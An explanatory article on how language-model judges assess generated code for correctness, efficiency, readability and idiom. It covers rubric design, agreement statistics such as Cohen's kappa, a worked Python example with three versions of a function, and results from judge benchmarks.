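# What language-model judges assess in generated code: correctness, efficiency, readability and idiomatic style

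## How a language model judges code, and how its verdicts are checked

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads code, or text about code, and assesses it. Another language model usually wrote the code or text, which may be a function generated from a description, a program translated from Java to Python, or a code summary, which is a short plain-language explanation of what some code does. Researchers use judges to compare code-writing models, and developers use them to choose among candidate solutions before anyone runs or reviews the code.

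Whoever sets up the judge chooses the qualities it should assess, which are called criteria. Functional correctness, the criterion used in most studies, is whether the program does what its specification requires on every permitted input. Efficiency is how much time and memory the program uses, readability is how easily a developer can understand it, and idiomatic style is the use of constructs and conventions that experienced programmers of the language expect. The rubric is the written description of the criteria and of what each score means.

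### What goes in and what comes out

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies of judges in software engineering, define the judge as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

judge(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of evaluation, C the criteria, X the code or text to assess, and R an optional reference, such as a solution known to work. The outputs are a verdict Y, which can be a grade, a ranking or a pick of the best candidate, and, optionally, an explanation E and advice F on improving the code. The formula has no separate slot for the task description, although a judge can hardly assess correctness without one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the programming task as a separate input, combining it in one prompt with the response or responses and an instruction to act as judge.

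In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) prompted each judge with a function's description, its signature (name and parameters) and a candidate implementation. In one version of the prompt, the judge had to answer 0 for a wrong implementation or 1 for a correct one and give a rationale. A simpler version left out the rationale. They supplied no reference solution, because a reviewer of new code normally has none. For code summaries, the prompt defined three criteria in one sentence each, and the judge had to score the summary from 1 to 5 on each.

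Researchers disagree slightly about what the term covers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, also count methods that use a language model to turn a candidate and a reference answer into numerical representations, then measure how close the two are. In an earlier version of their review, He and colleagues object that such a method can only measure similarity and cannot assess code on its own or give reasons. The narrower usage is more useful here because the point of using a judge is to assess criteria that similarity does not capture. A judge in this sense also only reads the code. Some newer systems let the model run code as well, which changes how much weight its verdict deserves.

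In pointwise judging, the judge scores one candidate on its own. In pairwise judging, it sees two candidates and chooses the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A few studies have the judge rank a longer list. A pairwise verdict is relative, so when both programs are broken, the winner is still broken. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing a program that passes all its tests with one that fails at least one. This works in an experiment, but someone with two candidates and no tests doesn't know whether either of them works. Pointwise scores allow an absolute threshold, provided that a score of 4 means the same thing from one program to the next.

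### Why researchers turned to judges

Before language-model judges, the standard way to evaluate generated code was to run it against tests. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of programming problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, estimates pass@k by generating n programs per problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail.

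Testing code by running it, though, requires someone to write tests that cover the specification and set up an environment with the right libraries and data. According to He and colleagues, test cases are especially hard to write for programs such as web scrapers or code that trains a machine-learning model. Pass@k also requires each output to be either correct or incorrect, so it doesn't suit tasks like writing comments, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

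The quick alternative was a reference-based metric, which scores a candidate by its textual similarity to a model answer. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in the candidate also occur in the reference and penalises candidates that are too short. ChrF++ does something similar with sequences of characters as well as words. Neither measures what the code does. Suppose the reference adds up the positive numbers in a list with the single line `return sum(x for x in xs if x > 0)`. BLEU will score a wrong candidate that copies this line but changes `>` to `<` above a correct one that uses a loop and a running total, because the wrong one shares more text with the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that programs which behaved differently from the reference often had higher BLEU scores than programs which behaved the same.

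Neither method measures readability, since a program can pass every test with variables called `a1` to `a40`. People can assess readability, but they are slow and expensive, and they tire. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic. In principle, a language-model judge needs no tests, reference solution or panel of developers, so the number of studies grew from one in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 26 in the first eight months of 2025.

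### Four things to check a verdict against

Checking a judge's score for a program requires a ground truth independent of the judge. Four kinds are in use.

The obvious way to check a judge's verdict on correctness is to run tests on the code. A failed test usually means the code has a bug, but passing is weaker evidence because the tests cover only some inputs. Both results depend on the quality of the tests, which can be surprisingly poor. Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 Java and Python problems, before using it. For 59 problems, the benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests. For nine more, a function with an empty body passed, and for another 18, a function that just returned a constant such as `null` or `0` passed. They removed these 86 problems, nearly a fifth of the benchmark. Keeping them would have caused some judges' correct verdicts to be counted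 as wrong.

Evaluators measure a program's efficiency by running it on chosen inputs and recording the time and memory it uses. The results hold only for those inputs on that machine. A program that compares every item in a list with every other may well be faster than a more sophisticated one on ten items but much slower on a million, so the choice of input sizes partly determines which program ranks as faster. Timings also vary from run to run, and they mean little for a program that returns wrong answers.

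Static analysis tools inspect source code without running it. Linters, the most familiar kind, flag unused variables, inconsistent formatting and departures from naming conventions. Checks based on rules like these give the same result every time and take very little computation, so there is little reason to use a language model for them. A linter can confirm that the name `data2` follows the convention, but not that the name helps a reader. RUM, a system He and colleagues describe for assessing test documents and scripts, uses fixed rules for syntax and naming and a language model for more subjective questions, such as readability.

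The remaining check is human judgment. Some studies commission ratings. Crupi and colleagues had nine people with code summarisation experience rate 1,163 summaries, with three raters for each, and treated the median rating as correct. Other studies collect choices that developers made while working. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used, among other data, records of which of two suggested completions a developer chose to insert into a file. Human judgments are the nearest thing to a ground truth for readability, but they show only what these people preferred under these conditions, and a developer can accept code that contains a bug.

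People also disagree with each other, which limits what any judge can be expected to achieve. When Mittal and colleagues had annotators repeat 30 of the choices in each of three settings, the annotators' majority matched the original developer 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat answers and 67% for requested edits. These figures are rough because the samples are small. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, which good guidelines reduce, but some of it isn't error. According to He and colleagues, "readability" is vague enough to allow several reasonable ratings of the same code, and a study that reduces them to one "gold" label loses real information.

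### Measuring agreement

Given a ground truth, the simplest statistic is accuracy, or raw agreement, which is the share of verdicts that match it. It is easy to understand but can mislead. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports 93.0% agreement on usability for its judge and 92.9% for humans. These figures only distinguish zero grades from non-zero ones, so they don't show that the judge can replace humans. Matching the exact quality level is a harder test, which the benchmark treats separately.

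Raw agreement also includes matches that would occur by chance. In an invented example, 60 of 100 programs pass their tests, and the judge accepts 45 of these and 20 of the 40 that fail.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Fails the tests | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the tests on 45 + 20 = 65 programs, so raw agreement is 65%. Now imagine a judge that accepts 65% of programs at random, without looking. It would agree with the tests on a pass 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of the time and on a fail 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% of the time, 53% in all. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining room above chance the real judge has covered:

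kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.65 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The best judge that Crupi and colleagues tested, GPT-4-turbo, reached 0.21 on Java functions. They call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", but that label is a convention, and GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the failing programs.

The table separates two errors that kappa merges. The judge falsely accepts 20 of the 40 programs that fail the tests and falsely rejects 15 of the 60 that pass. Kappa also depends on the mix of programs, even when these error rates stay the same. If the same judge assessed 200 programs of which 180 pass, it would accept 135 of those and 10 of the 20 that fail. Raw agreement would rise to 72.5%, but chance agreement would rise to 68%, and kappa would fall to 0.14. Accuracy and kappa both change with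 the mix, so neither is directly comparable across benchmarks.

Raw agreement and kappa are closer together on a balanced sample. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents obey constraints, checked its judge against five human evaluators on 480 items and found 89.4% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.78. These figures imply chance agreement of about 52%.

Kappa in this form suits two raters and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, works when some ratings are missing, and can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. It is most useful for comparing a judge with the people it is meant to stand in for, because a judge's alpha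 is hard to interpret without knowing how well those people agree. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), which concerns automated build workflows on GitHub, two annotators agreed at an alpha of 0.82, and the best of five judges agreed with the human ratings at 0.70.

Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only their order. If people give four programs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, all three correlations are perfect although no scores match. The judge ranks the programs correctly, but a rule such as "merge anything that scores 4 or more" would accept the program that people scored 3. Here too, the judge's result should be compared with how well people match each other. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the Pearson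 correlation between the two human raters was 0.86 for translated code, 0.80 for generated code and 0.74 for summaries.

He and colleagues doubt that these statistics suit the purpose. Alpha treats all raters as interchangeable peers, whereas these studies take the human ratings as correct and test the model against them. The statistics also assume that errors are random, but a language model's errors tend to be systematic, so they don't average out over a large sample. They recommend comparing the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's. They also recommend reporting separate results for items on which people agreed and items on which they didn't, which takes almost no extra work.

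A pairwise judge may favour whichever candidate comes first, so it also needs a check of position consistency, meaning whether it keeps its choice when the two candidates swap places. Studies differ in how they account for this when reporting accuracy. Jiang and colleagues judge every pair in both orders and average the results, so a judge that always picks the first candidate scores 50%. Mittal and colleagues report overall accuracy alongside a second figure that excludes every pair on which the judge's choice changed with the order. For code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.6% on the first measure and 68.1% on the second, so a reader who sees only one figure needs to know which measure it is. Order can also affect pointwise judging. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the score can shift with the order in which a rubric lists its score options.

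Even with the order fixed, a judge may give different answers to the same prompt, or may not give a usable verdict at all. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) measures whether repeated answers agree, which it calls test-retest consistency. It also found that one small judge specialised for code returned a usable verdict about 99% of the time, while a general-purpose model from the same Qwen family did so about 44% of the time and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. Wang and colleagues penalise a missing verdict with a score of −1, or count it as a tie in a pairwise comparison. Crupi and colleagues report missing verdicts separately and compute accuracy on the rest, which makes a judge look more accurate than it is if it tends to give no verdict on hard cases.

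## Choosing and defining the criteria

Agreement between a judge and a ground truth means little unless both measure the same quality. Published rubrics define terms like "correctness" and "readability" in different and overlapping ways, so anyone setting up a judge has to decide which criteria to include and write down what each one covers.

### Which criteria studies use

He et al. sorted their 42 studies by what the judge assessed. Twenty-seven covered generated code, eight covered code summaries and two covered translated code. The rest covered other material, such as bug reports, requirements documents and patches. A study can appear in more than one category.

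Correctness dominates their table of criteria. Of the 27 studies of generated code, 21 list some form of correctness, and eight of those list nothing else. Most of the other six use a near-synonym such as accuracy or "requirement satisfaction rate". Readability appears by name in three studies, efficiency in two and idiomatic usage in one. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) covers all three, but the table lists them only as "coding preferences". A likely reason for the imbalance is that code benchmarks come with tests, which make a correctness verdict easy to check, whereas studying readability requires recruiting developers. A report that judges work well on code is therefore probably based on evidence about correctness.

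He and colleagues divide the criteria for generated code into functionality and quality. Functionality consists of functional correctness and error handling, meaning how the program deals with edge cases, exceptions and invalid inputs. Quality has six parts:

- efficiency
- helpfulness
- readability, which includes fluency, clarity and conciseness
- stylistic consistency, meaning adherence to coding standards and best practices
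- similarity to a reference solution
- minor anomalies, such as unused variables

This works as a checklist, but the categories overlap. Helpfulness is listed under quality, but one of its purposes is to separate partly correct programs from useless ones, which makes it a lenient grade for correctness. Similarity to a reference is hardly a quality, since a good program can look nothing like the reference. Error handling belongs to functional correctness if the specification says what to do with invalid input; otherwise it is an extra. Even specialists define these terms inconsistently. In the earlier version of the review, He and colleagues described functionality as covering maintainability and clarity, almost the opposite of the definition they later adopted.

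Criteria can also come from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that lists nine characteristics of software quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, uses four of them: functional suitability (that is, correctness), performance efficiency, maintainability and security. Idiomatic style is not a separate characteristic in this scheme, and Kadam puts it under readability and maintainability, together with naming, structure, complexity and documentation. This grouping is convenient for a survey, but someone setting up a judge has good reason to keep idiom and readability separate, because newcomers can't always follow the code an expert expects.

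### One task and three programs

The differences are easier to see in a small example, a Python function that returns the items that occur more than once in a list, in order of first appearance. For `[3, 1, 3, 1, 2]`, it should return `[3, 1]`.

Version A uses plain loops and checks whether items are already in a list:

```python
def repeated_a(items):
    seen = []
    repeated = []
    for item in items:
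        if item in seen:
            repeated.append(item)
        else:
            seen.append(item)
    result = []
    for item in seen:
        if item in repeated:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

Version B uses `Counter`, a class from Python's standard library that counts how often each item occurs, and a list comprehension, which builds a list in a single expression:

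```python
from collections import Counter

def repeated_b(items):
    return [item for item, n in Counter(items).items() if n > 1]
```

Version C is shorter still, and builds a set:

```python
def repeated_c(items):
    return {item for item in items if items.count(item) > 1}
```

A is correct but slow on long lists. Each check of `item in seen` may compare the item with everything in `seen`, so the work grows with the square of the list's length, and 10,000 different items need about 50 million comparisons.

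B goes through the list once and then through the distinct items once, about 20,000 steps in all. It also gets the order right, because a `Counter` keeps items in the order they were first added. But B only works with hashable items, meaning that Python can compute a fixed number from each one to look it up quickly. Numbers and strings are hashable, but lists aren't, because their contents can change, so B stops with an error when given a list of lists.

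C is wrong because a Python set has no dependable order, so C returns the right items but loses their order of first appearance. Although the code is short, it is also slow, because `items.count(item)` scans the whole list for every item. For 10,000 items, that is 100 million comparisons, more than A makes.

### The same word in different rubrics

*ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) presents one of the earliest rubrics for judging code. Its two criteria are usefulness and functional correctness. The prompt instructs the judge to assess one criterion at a time by identifying what the problem requires, checking whether the code covers it, and giving a score from 0 to 4.

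Every level of usefulness has a description. A score of 1 means that the snippet contains something relevant but writing the solution from scratch would be easier, 2 means that it needs significant changes, 3 that it needs slight ones, and 4 that "it solves the problem". For functional correctness, only the lowest and highest scores have descriptions, with 0 for a program that fails all possible tests and 4 for one that passes all of them, so the judge has to interpret 1, 2 and 3 without guidance. The judge also runs no tests, so it has to estimate how the program would do on them.

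Version C would get a low mark for correctness but probably a 3 for usefulness, because a developer could repair it in a minute. Anyone who reads only the usefulness score will overrate C. The two scores can't differ this way at the top of the usefulness scale, because a snippet has to solve the problem to earn a 4.

Zhuo tested GPT-3.5 as a judge of both usefulness and correctness. For usefulness, Zhuo compared the judge's scores with developers' ratings of code that five models had written for 472 short Python problems. The Kendall correlation within each problem averaged 0.56, against 0.51 for the best similarity metric. For correctness, Zhuo compared the scores with the results of executed tests on HumanEval problems in four programming languages, and the correlation averaged 0.34, against 0.25 for the best alternative. The judge tracked developers' opinions better than test results,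 though the two correlations aren't strictly comparable because the developers' ratings have more levels than pass or fail. The usefulness comparison also had the advantage that Zhuo modelled the judge's criteria on the developers' scale, so the judge and the developers were answering nearly the same question. The developers gave the benchmark's own reference solutions an average of only 3.4 out of 4.

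Weyssow and colleagues defined five preferences that go beyond correctness: instruction following, code explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. They collected 10,000 programming instructions, had four models answer each one, and used GPT-3.5 to score the answers from 1 to 5. Each instruction was assigned only one preference, so no answer has scores for both readability and efficiency, and the data can't show whether there is a trade-off between the two.

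In the paper, readability means clarity through structure, style, documentation and comments. The rubric given to the judge focuses much more on comments. Its criteria include whether they are succinct and relevant, and only code with comprehensive comments can get the top score. In a published example, one model's implementation of a search algorithm received 2 out of 5 with the rationale that "the code is clear, but the comments are minimal". Versions A, B and C have no comments, so each would probably score 1 or 2. Adding a good comment to C would raise its score without fixing its bug.

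The other rubrics overlap too. The coding style rubric covers readability, maintainability, efficiency and adherence to idiom, so A would lose points for slowness under both efficiency and style. The efficiency rubric also covers whether the chosen algorithms are accurate, so C could lose points there for being wrong. Weyssow and colleagues also used the scores to train a code-writing model, and training on them rewards comments as part of readability. For a smaller benchmark of 500 instructions, they switched to a scale of 1 to 10 and added a reference response to the prompt, so its scores can't be compared directly with those in the dataset.

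Rubrics from 2026 still combine several criteria in one score. *Code Broker* (2026), a code assessment tool made of several language-model agents, has a "style" score that covers naming, readability, documentation and compliance with PEP 8, the official style guide for Python. *SmellBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents restructure existing code, combines much the same things under "code quality", with a top score for code that is "clean, idiomatic, well-named, easy to maintain". Its lowest score, for code that is significantly less readable than before, compares the new code with the old, but the top score describes only the new code, so it is unclear how to score an edit that turns terrible code into mediocre code. Even the criteria that Mittal and colleagues inferred from developers' choices include pairs such as "efficiency and simplicity", and A, which is simple but slow, would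 do well on one and badly on the other.

Combining several qualities in one criterion is worst when it mixes style with behaviour. A judge prompt in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, defines consistency as covering "variable naming, formatting, and logic". A low score might mean that the code mixes two naming conventions or that its logic is inconsistent, and readers can't tell which from the score.

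*PRISM* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, scores correctness, completeness, efficiency and readability separately and describes every band of a 0-to-10 scale. Its judge also sees test inputs and outputs. This is more careful than most, but two details would cause trouble. A correctness score of 7 to 9 allows "minor bugs or edge-case issues", while 4 to 6 is for programs with major issues that fail some tests. Program C has sound core logic and fails some tests, so it fits both bands. For efficiency, a score of 0 means "not assessable", so missing information is recorded as the worst possible result and lowers any average. It should be left blank instead.

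A trained judge also takes its definitions from examples. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained models to score code on five criteria. It sensibly separated time from memory, since a program can often save time by storing more. Its tests of readability and maintainability mostly used pairs of programs from before and after a GitHub change that several language models agreed had improved the style. In practice, readability in that benchmark means whatever language models recognise as developers tidying up their code. That may be a good definition, but it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the code faster.

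### Working definitions

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) offers a simple way to avoid most overlap between criteria. Under its instructions for writing rubrics, each item should assess exactly one aspect, and the items together should cover everything without overlapping. Complete separation is probably impossible, since idiomatic code is usually easier for an experienced programmer to read. But the other criteria can at least exclude correctness. For example, a judge can assess how easily a developer would understand a program without penalising it for being wrong.

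The table defines the criteria so that they overlap as little as possible. The scales are the ones judges typically use, while measurements have their own units.

| Criterion | Definition | What could check it | Typical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The program does what the specification requires on every permitted input | Executed tests, including edge cases | Correct or incorrect; 0–4; 0–10 |
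| Efficiency | The time and memory the program uses on inputs of a stated kind and size | Run time, instruction counts and peak memory; analysis of how the work grows with the input | 1–5; 0–10 |
| Readability | How easily a developer can understand the code | Developers' ratings; questions about what the code does | 1–5; 0–10 |
| Idiomatic style | Use of the constructs and conventions that experienced programmers of the language expect | Linters for mechanical rules; experienced developers for the rest | 1–5, often merged with readability |
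| Usefulness | How much work the code saves someone who needs a solution | Developers' ratings; how much they have to change | 0–4 |

Code summaries and translations need some criteria of their own, such as whether a summary covers what the code does.

The right-hand columns matter when choosing criteria as well as when defining them. *Trace2Eval* scores coding agents from 0 to 2 on each of 11 dimensions and specifies the evidence for each one. Seven need only the source code, while the other four, which include code execution and the look of the interface, need a running program or a rendered page. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also matches methods to criteria, using tests for correctness wherever tests can determine it, shell commands for build and formatting checks, and a language model for readability and adherence to a project's conventions.

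One of the benchmark's tasks shows why idiom deserves its own criterion. It asks for a C++ helper function that prints every warning in a program. The project's maintainers expect every line of a long warning to go through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so testing it can't detect the difference. But if somebody later changes where the helper writes, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. The benchmark treats this as a reason to reject the solution outright.

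On a scale from 0 to 4, with the working definitions above, reasonable scores for the three Python versions would be:

| Version | Functional correctness | Efficiency | Readability | Idiomatic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: loops and lists | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B: `Counter` | 4 if all items are hashable, lower otherwise | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C: set comprehension | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Other people would choose somewhat different numbers, especially for readability. A shows every step, but the reader has to keep track of three lists. B fits on one line, but that line doesn't show that the order is right, and a reader who doesn't know how `Counter` stores its items may suspect a bug. A beginner could easily prefer A. C reads almost like the task description and is the easiest to follow, but it is the only one that fails on an ordinary list of numbers. Its comprehension is idiomatic Python, but experienced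 programmers avoid calling `count` inside one. Averaging the four scores would give C 2.0 and A 2.25, so a program that works would score only slightly higher than one that doesn't.

The efficiency scores also depend on the choice of input. With 10,000 items but only five distinct values, `seen` never holds more than five items, and A runs quickly. A's score of 1 applies only to long lists with many distinct values, and the rubric has to specify that kind of input if two judges are to give the same score.

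### Which inputs the specification permits

Correctness is harder to define than it looks, because the definition depends on which inputs count as "permitted". The task description for the three programs mentions "items" but doesn't specify what they may be, so whoever writes the tests will decide, perhaps without noticing. In the table below, the test converts C's set to a list before comparing it with the expected answer.

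| Input | Expected | A | B | C, as a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2]` | `[]` | `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[1, 2, 2, 1]` | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` |
| `[3, 1, 3, 1]` | `[3, 1]` | `[3, 1]` | `[3, 1]` | `[1, 3]` |
| `[[1], [2], [1]]` | `[[1]]` | `[[1]]` | error | error |

C passes the first test because nothing repeats, so there is no order to lose. In standard Python it passes the second by luck, because a set of small whole numbers tends to come out in ascending order. C fails only the third test, and it would pass that one too if the test sorted both lists before comparing them. With strings instead of numbers, C's order can vary from run to run, so the same test may sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

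B passes every test that contains only numbers, no matter how many are run. Only a test with an unhashable item, like the one in the last row, reveals its limitation. More generally, Paul and colleagues note that tests usually use well-formed inputs that follow from stated preconditions, so they can miss subtle violations of what a function is supposed to accept.

Suppose a judge calls B incorrect because it can't handle lists. If the test suite contains only numbers, this counts as a false rejection and the judge loses a point for identifying a real limitation, while a judge that misses it and accepts B gains the point. Somebody has to decide what the function should accept, because neither more numeric tests nor a better judge can settle the disagreement. If the specification requires all items to be hashable, B is correct and the best of the three. If it allows items of any type, B is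 wrong and A is the only correct version. The judge's prompt needs to state this requirement, and the tests need a case that enforces it.

### Trying out the rubric

A rubric needs testing before it is used to score thousands of programs. For every task in their benchmark, Lu and colleagues have the author write four solutions intended to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to see whether the rubric separates them. The author also tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it.

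Versions A, B and C can serve the same purpose on a small scale. A judge that marks A down for correctness is letting speed or style affect the correctness score. One that gives C full marks for correctness has overlooked the order, and one that gives C the lowest mark for readability is probably lowering two scores for the same bug.

Rubric wording that works for people may not work for a judge. *Trace2Eval* first refined its score descriptions until human annotators agreed closely, then gave the same descriptions to the judge, whose scores didn't match the human ones well enough. Over several rounds, it rewrote the judge's instructions to state what evidence each score requires and where the boundaries between scores lie, leaving the dimensions, weights and human scores unchanged. The judge then reached human-level agreement on several dimensions, but not all. Anyone who tunes a rubric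 this way should set aside some human-scored programs for the final check, because instructions rewritten to fit one set of scores may fit the next set less well.

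## Judging functional correctness against executed tests

Running tests makes it easy to check a judge's verdict on correctness, but the results vary widely between studies. In one study, GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. In another, GPT-4o rejected nearly nine in ten correct Python functions under one prompt. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the programs and what they asked the judge.

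### Accepting or rejecting a single function

Crupi and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and six open models from the CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder families, with between 1.3 and 34 billion parameters, as judges. After they removed the faulty CoderEval problems, 184 remained in Java and 190 in Python, and the same eight models wrote solutions to these. Including the human-written reference solutions, there were 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions for each judge to assess, one at a time and with no reference for comparison.

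Each judge went through the whole set with four different prompts. Two asked for a 0-or-1 verdict, with or without a rationale. A chain-of-thought prompt had the judge reason step by step about the function, then gave it back its own reasoning and asked for a yes or no. The remaining prompt came from CodeJudge, a method discussed below. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, with these kappas against the test results:

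| Prompt | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with rationale | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Verdict only | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Chain of thought | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| CodeJudge | 0.15 | 0.11 |

With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the passing Java functions and 50% of the failing ones. It was stricter in Python, accepting 46% of the passing functions and 35% of the failing ones, but no better at telling them apart. If half of a batch of Java functions were correct, 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.50), or 59%, of those it accepted would be correct. The figure for Python would be 57%, so in both languages accepted functions would be only slightly more likely to be correct than the 50% expected from picking at random.

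The smaller models were worse. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82% of passing Java functions and 79% of failing ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. CodeLlama 34B matched GPT-4-turbo's score of 0.21 in Java when asked for only a verdict, but it scored 0.03 in Python with the same prompt, so the Java result looks like luck.

Competition problems gave similar results in the same period. In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) had 12 models sort 1,860 solutions into three groups: correct, unable to compile, and wrong in some other way. The last group contained 81.2% of the solutions, so a judge could reach that accuracy by always choosing it. GPT-4o reached 84.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly below 81.2%. On macro F1, which gives each group equal weight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 51 out of 100, against 26 for random answers.

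The same benchmark is also evidence against choosing a judge by its coding ability. GPT-4o wrote correct code for 120 of the tasks, but it judged other models' code correctly on only 31 of those. Easier problems weren't consistently easier to judge. GPT-4o's macro F1 was 39 on introductory problems and 48 on competition problems.

All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The causes of their errors are still worth knowing, because some have little to do with the model.

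### Where the errors come from

Crupi and colleagues randomly sampled 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each judge and examined what caused them. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge failed to detect wrong behaviour, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, the function needed particular objects or other code elements that the judge lacked information about. Another 27% came from ambiguous requirements, which they don't consider real failures of the judge. A better model with the same prompt would have had the same trouble with these requirements.

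Missing context explains some of the judges' individual errors but not their poor results overall. Crupi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems whose functions don't depend on outside code, and the judges did no better.

In 33% of false rejections, the judge reported a defect that didn't exist, either criticising statements that weren't in the function or listing a requirement as missing when the code implemented it. In 19%, it misread what a statement does. Less often, it objected to a standard library call because it couldn't see the code behind it, or marked a correct function as wrong because it was slow. In a few cases the judge was right, and the tests had passed a broken function.

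These shares weight all eight judges equally, including the ones that were close to guessing. They are useful as a list of mistakes to look for, but not for predicting how often a stronger judge will make each one.

### Choosing between a passing and a failing program

Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from 1,055 competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They had strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the problems several times, ran the tests, and paired passing responses with failing ones. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs in three groups:

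- code generation (2,103 pairs), where the judge chooses between two solutions
- code repair (2,409), where it sees a broken program with its error message and chooses between two fixes
- test generation (840), where it chooses between two test cases, one of which has the wrong expected output

The prompt instructed general-purpose judges to solve the problem first, compare both candidates with their own solution, and pick one, with no ties allowed. Random guessing would score 50%. The table lists eight of the 26 judges.

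| Judge | Type | Code generation | Repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning, trained as a judge | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% |
| Prometheus-14B | Trained as a judge | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
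| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Trained as a judge | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, did far better than the rest. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B by 14 points on code generation despite having about a ninth of the parameters. Training a model specifically to judge helped surprisingly little. RM-R1-32B scored nine points below Qwen3-32B, an ordinary reasoning model of the same size. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges' training data contains too little code.

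Jiang and colleagues also report the benchmark's results by difficulty, which they defined by how many of the top judges had got each pair right. Low scores on the hard pairs are therefore partly a result of how the pairs were sorted. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.9% of the easy code-generation pairs right but only 62.2% of the hard ones, and many other judges scored below 50% on the hard ones.

Judges' accuracy also depended heavily on which model wrote the code. Across 12 judges, average accuracy was 79% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that the benchmark only includes a problem if the model got it right in one attempt and wrong in another. For a stronger model, those problems are harder and the mistakes are probably subtler. Testing a judge on an old model's bugs will therefore overstate how accurately it can assess a new model's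 code.

Swapping the order of the two candidates changed accuracy by up to 14 points. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three tasks when the working program came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the working program first in code generation, but second in repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Jiang and colleagues also collected five solutions per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a working solution to every broken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code and 42% on its own.

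### Why choosing is easier than accepting

Pairwise accuracy around 80% is partly a real improvement on GPT-4-turbo's kappa of 0.21, but choosing between two programs is also easier than judging one. A judge that has to accept or reject a single program needs a cutoff, and if it is too lenient or too strict, it will make many errors even when it can tell good code from bad. In a pair, leniency towards both programs cancels out. The judge only has to prefer the working program, and the experimenter has guaranteed that one of them works. Comparing the programs can also help the judge find the bug, which is probably in the loop condition if that is the main difference between them.

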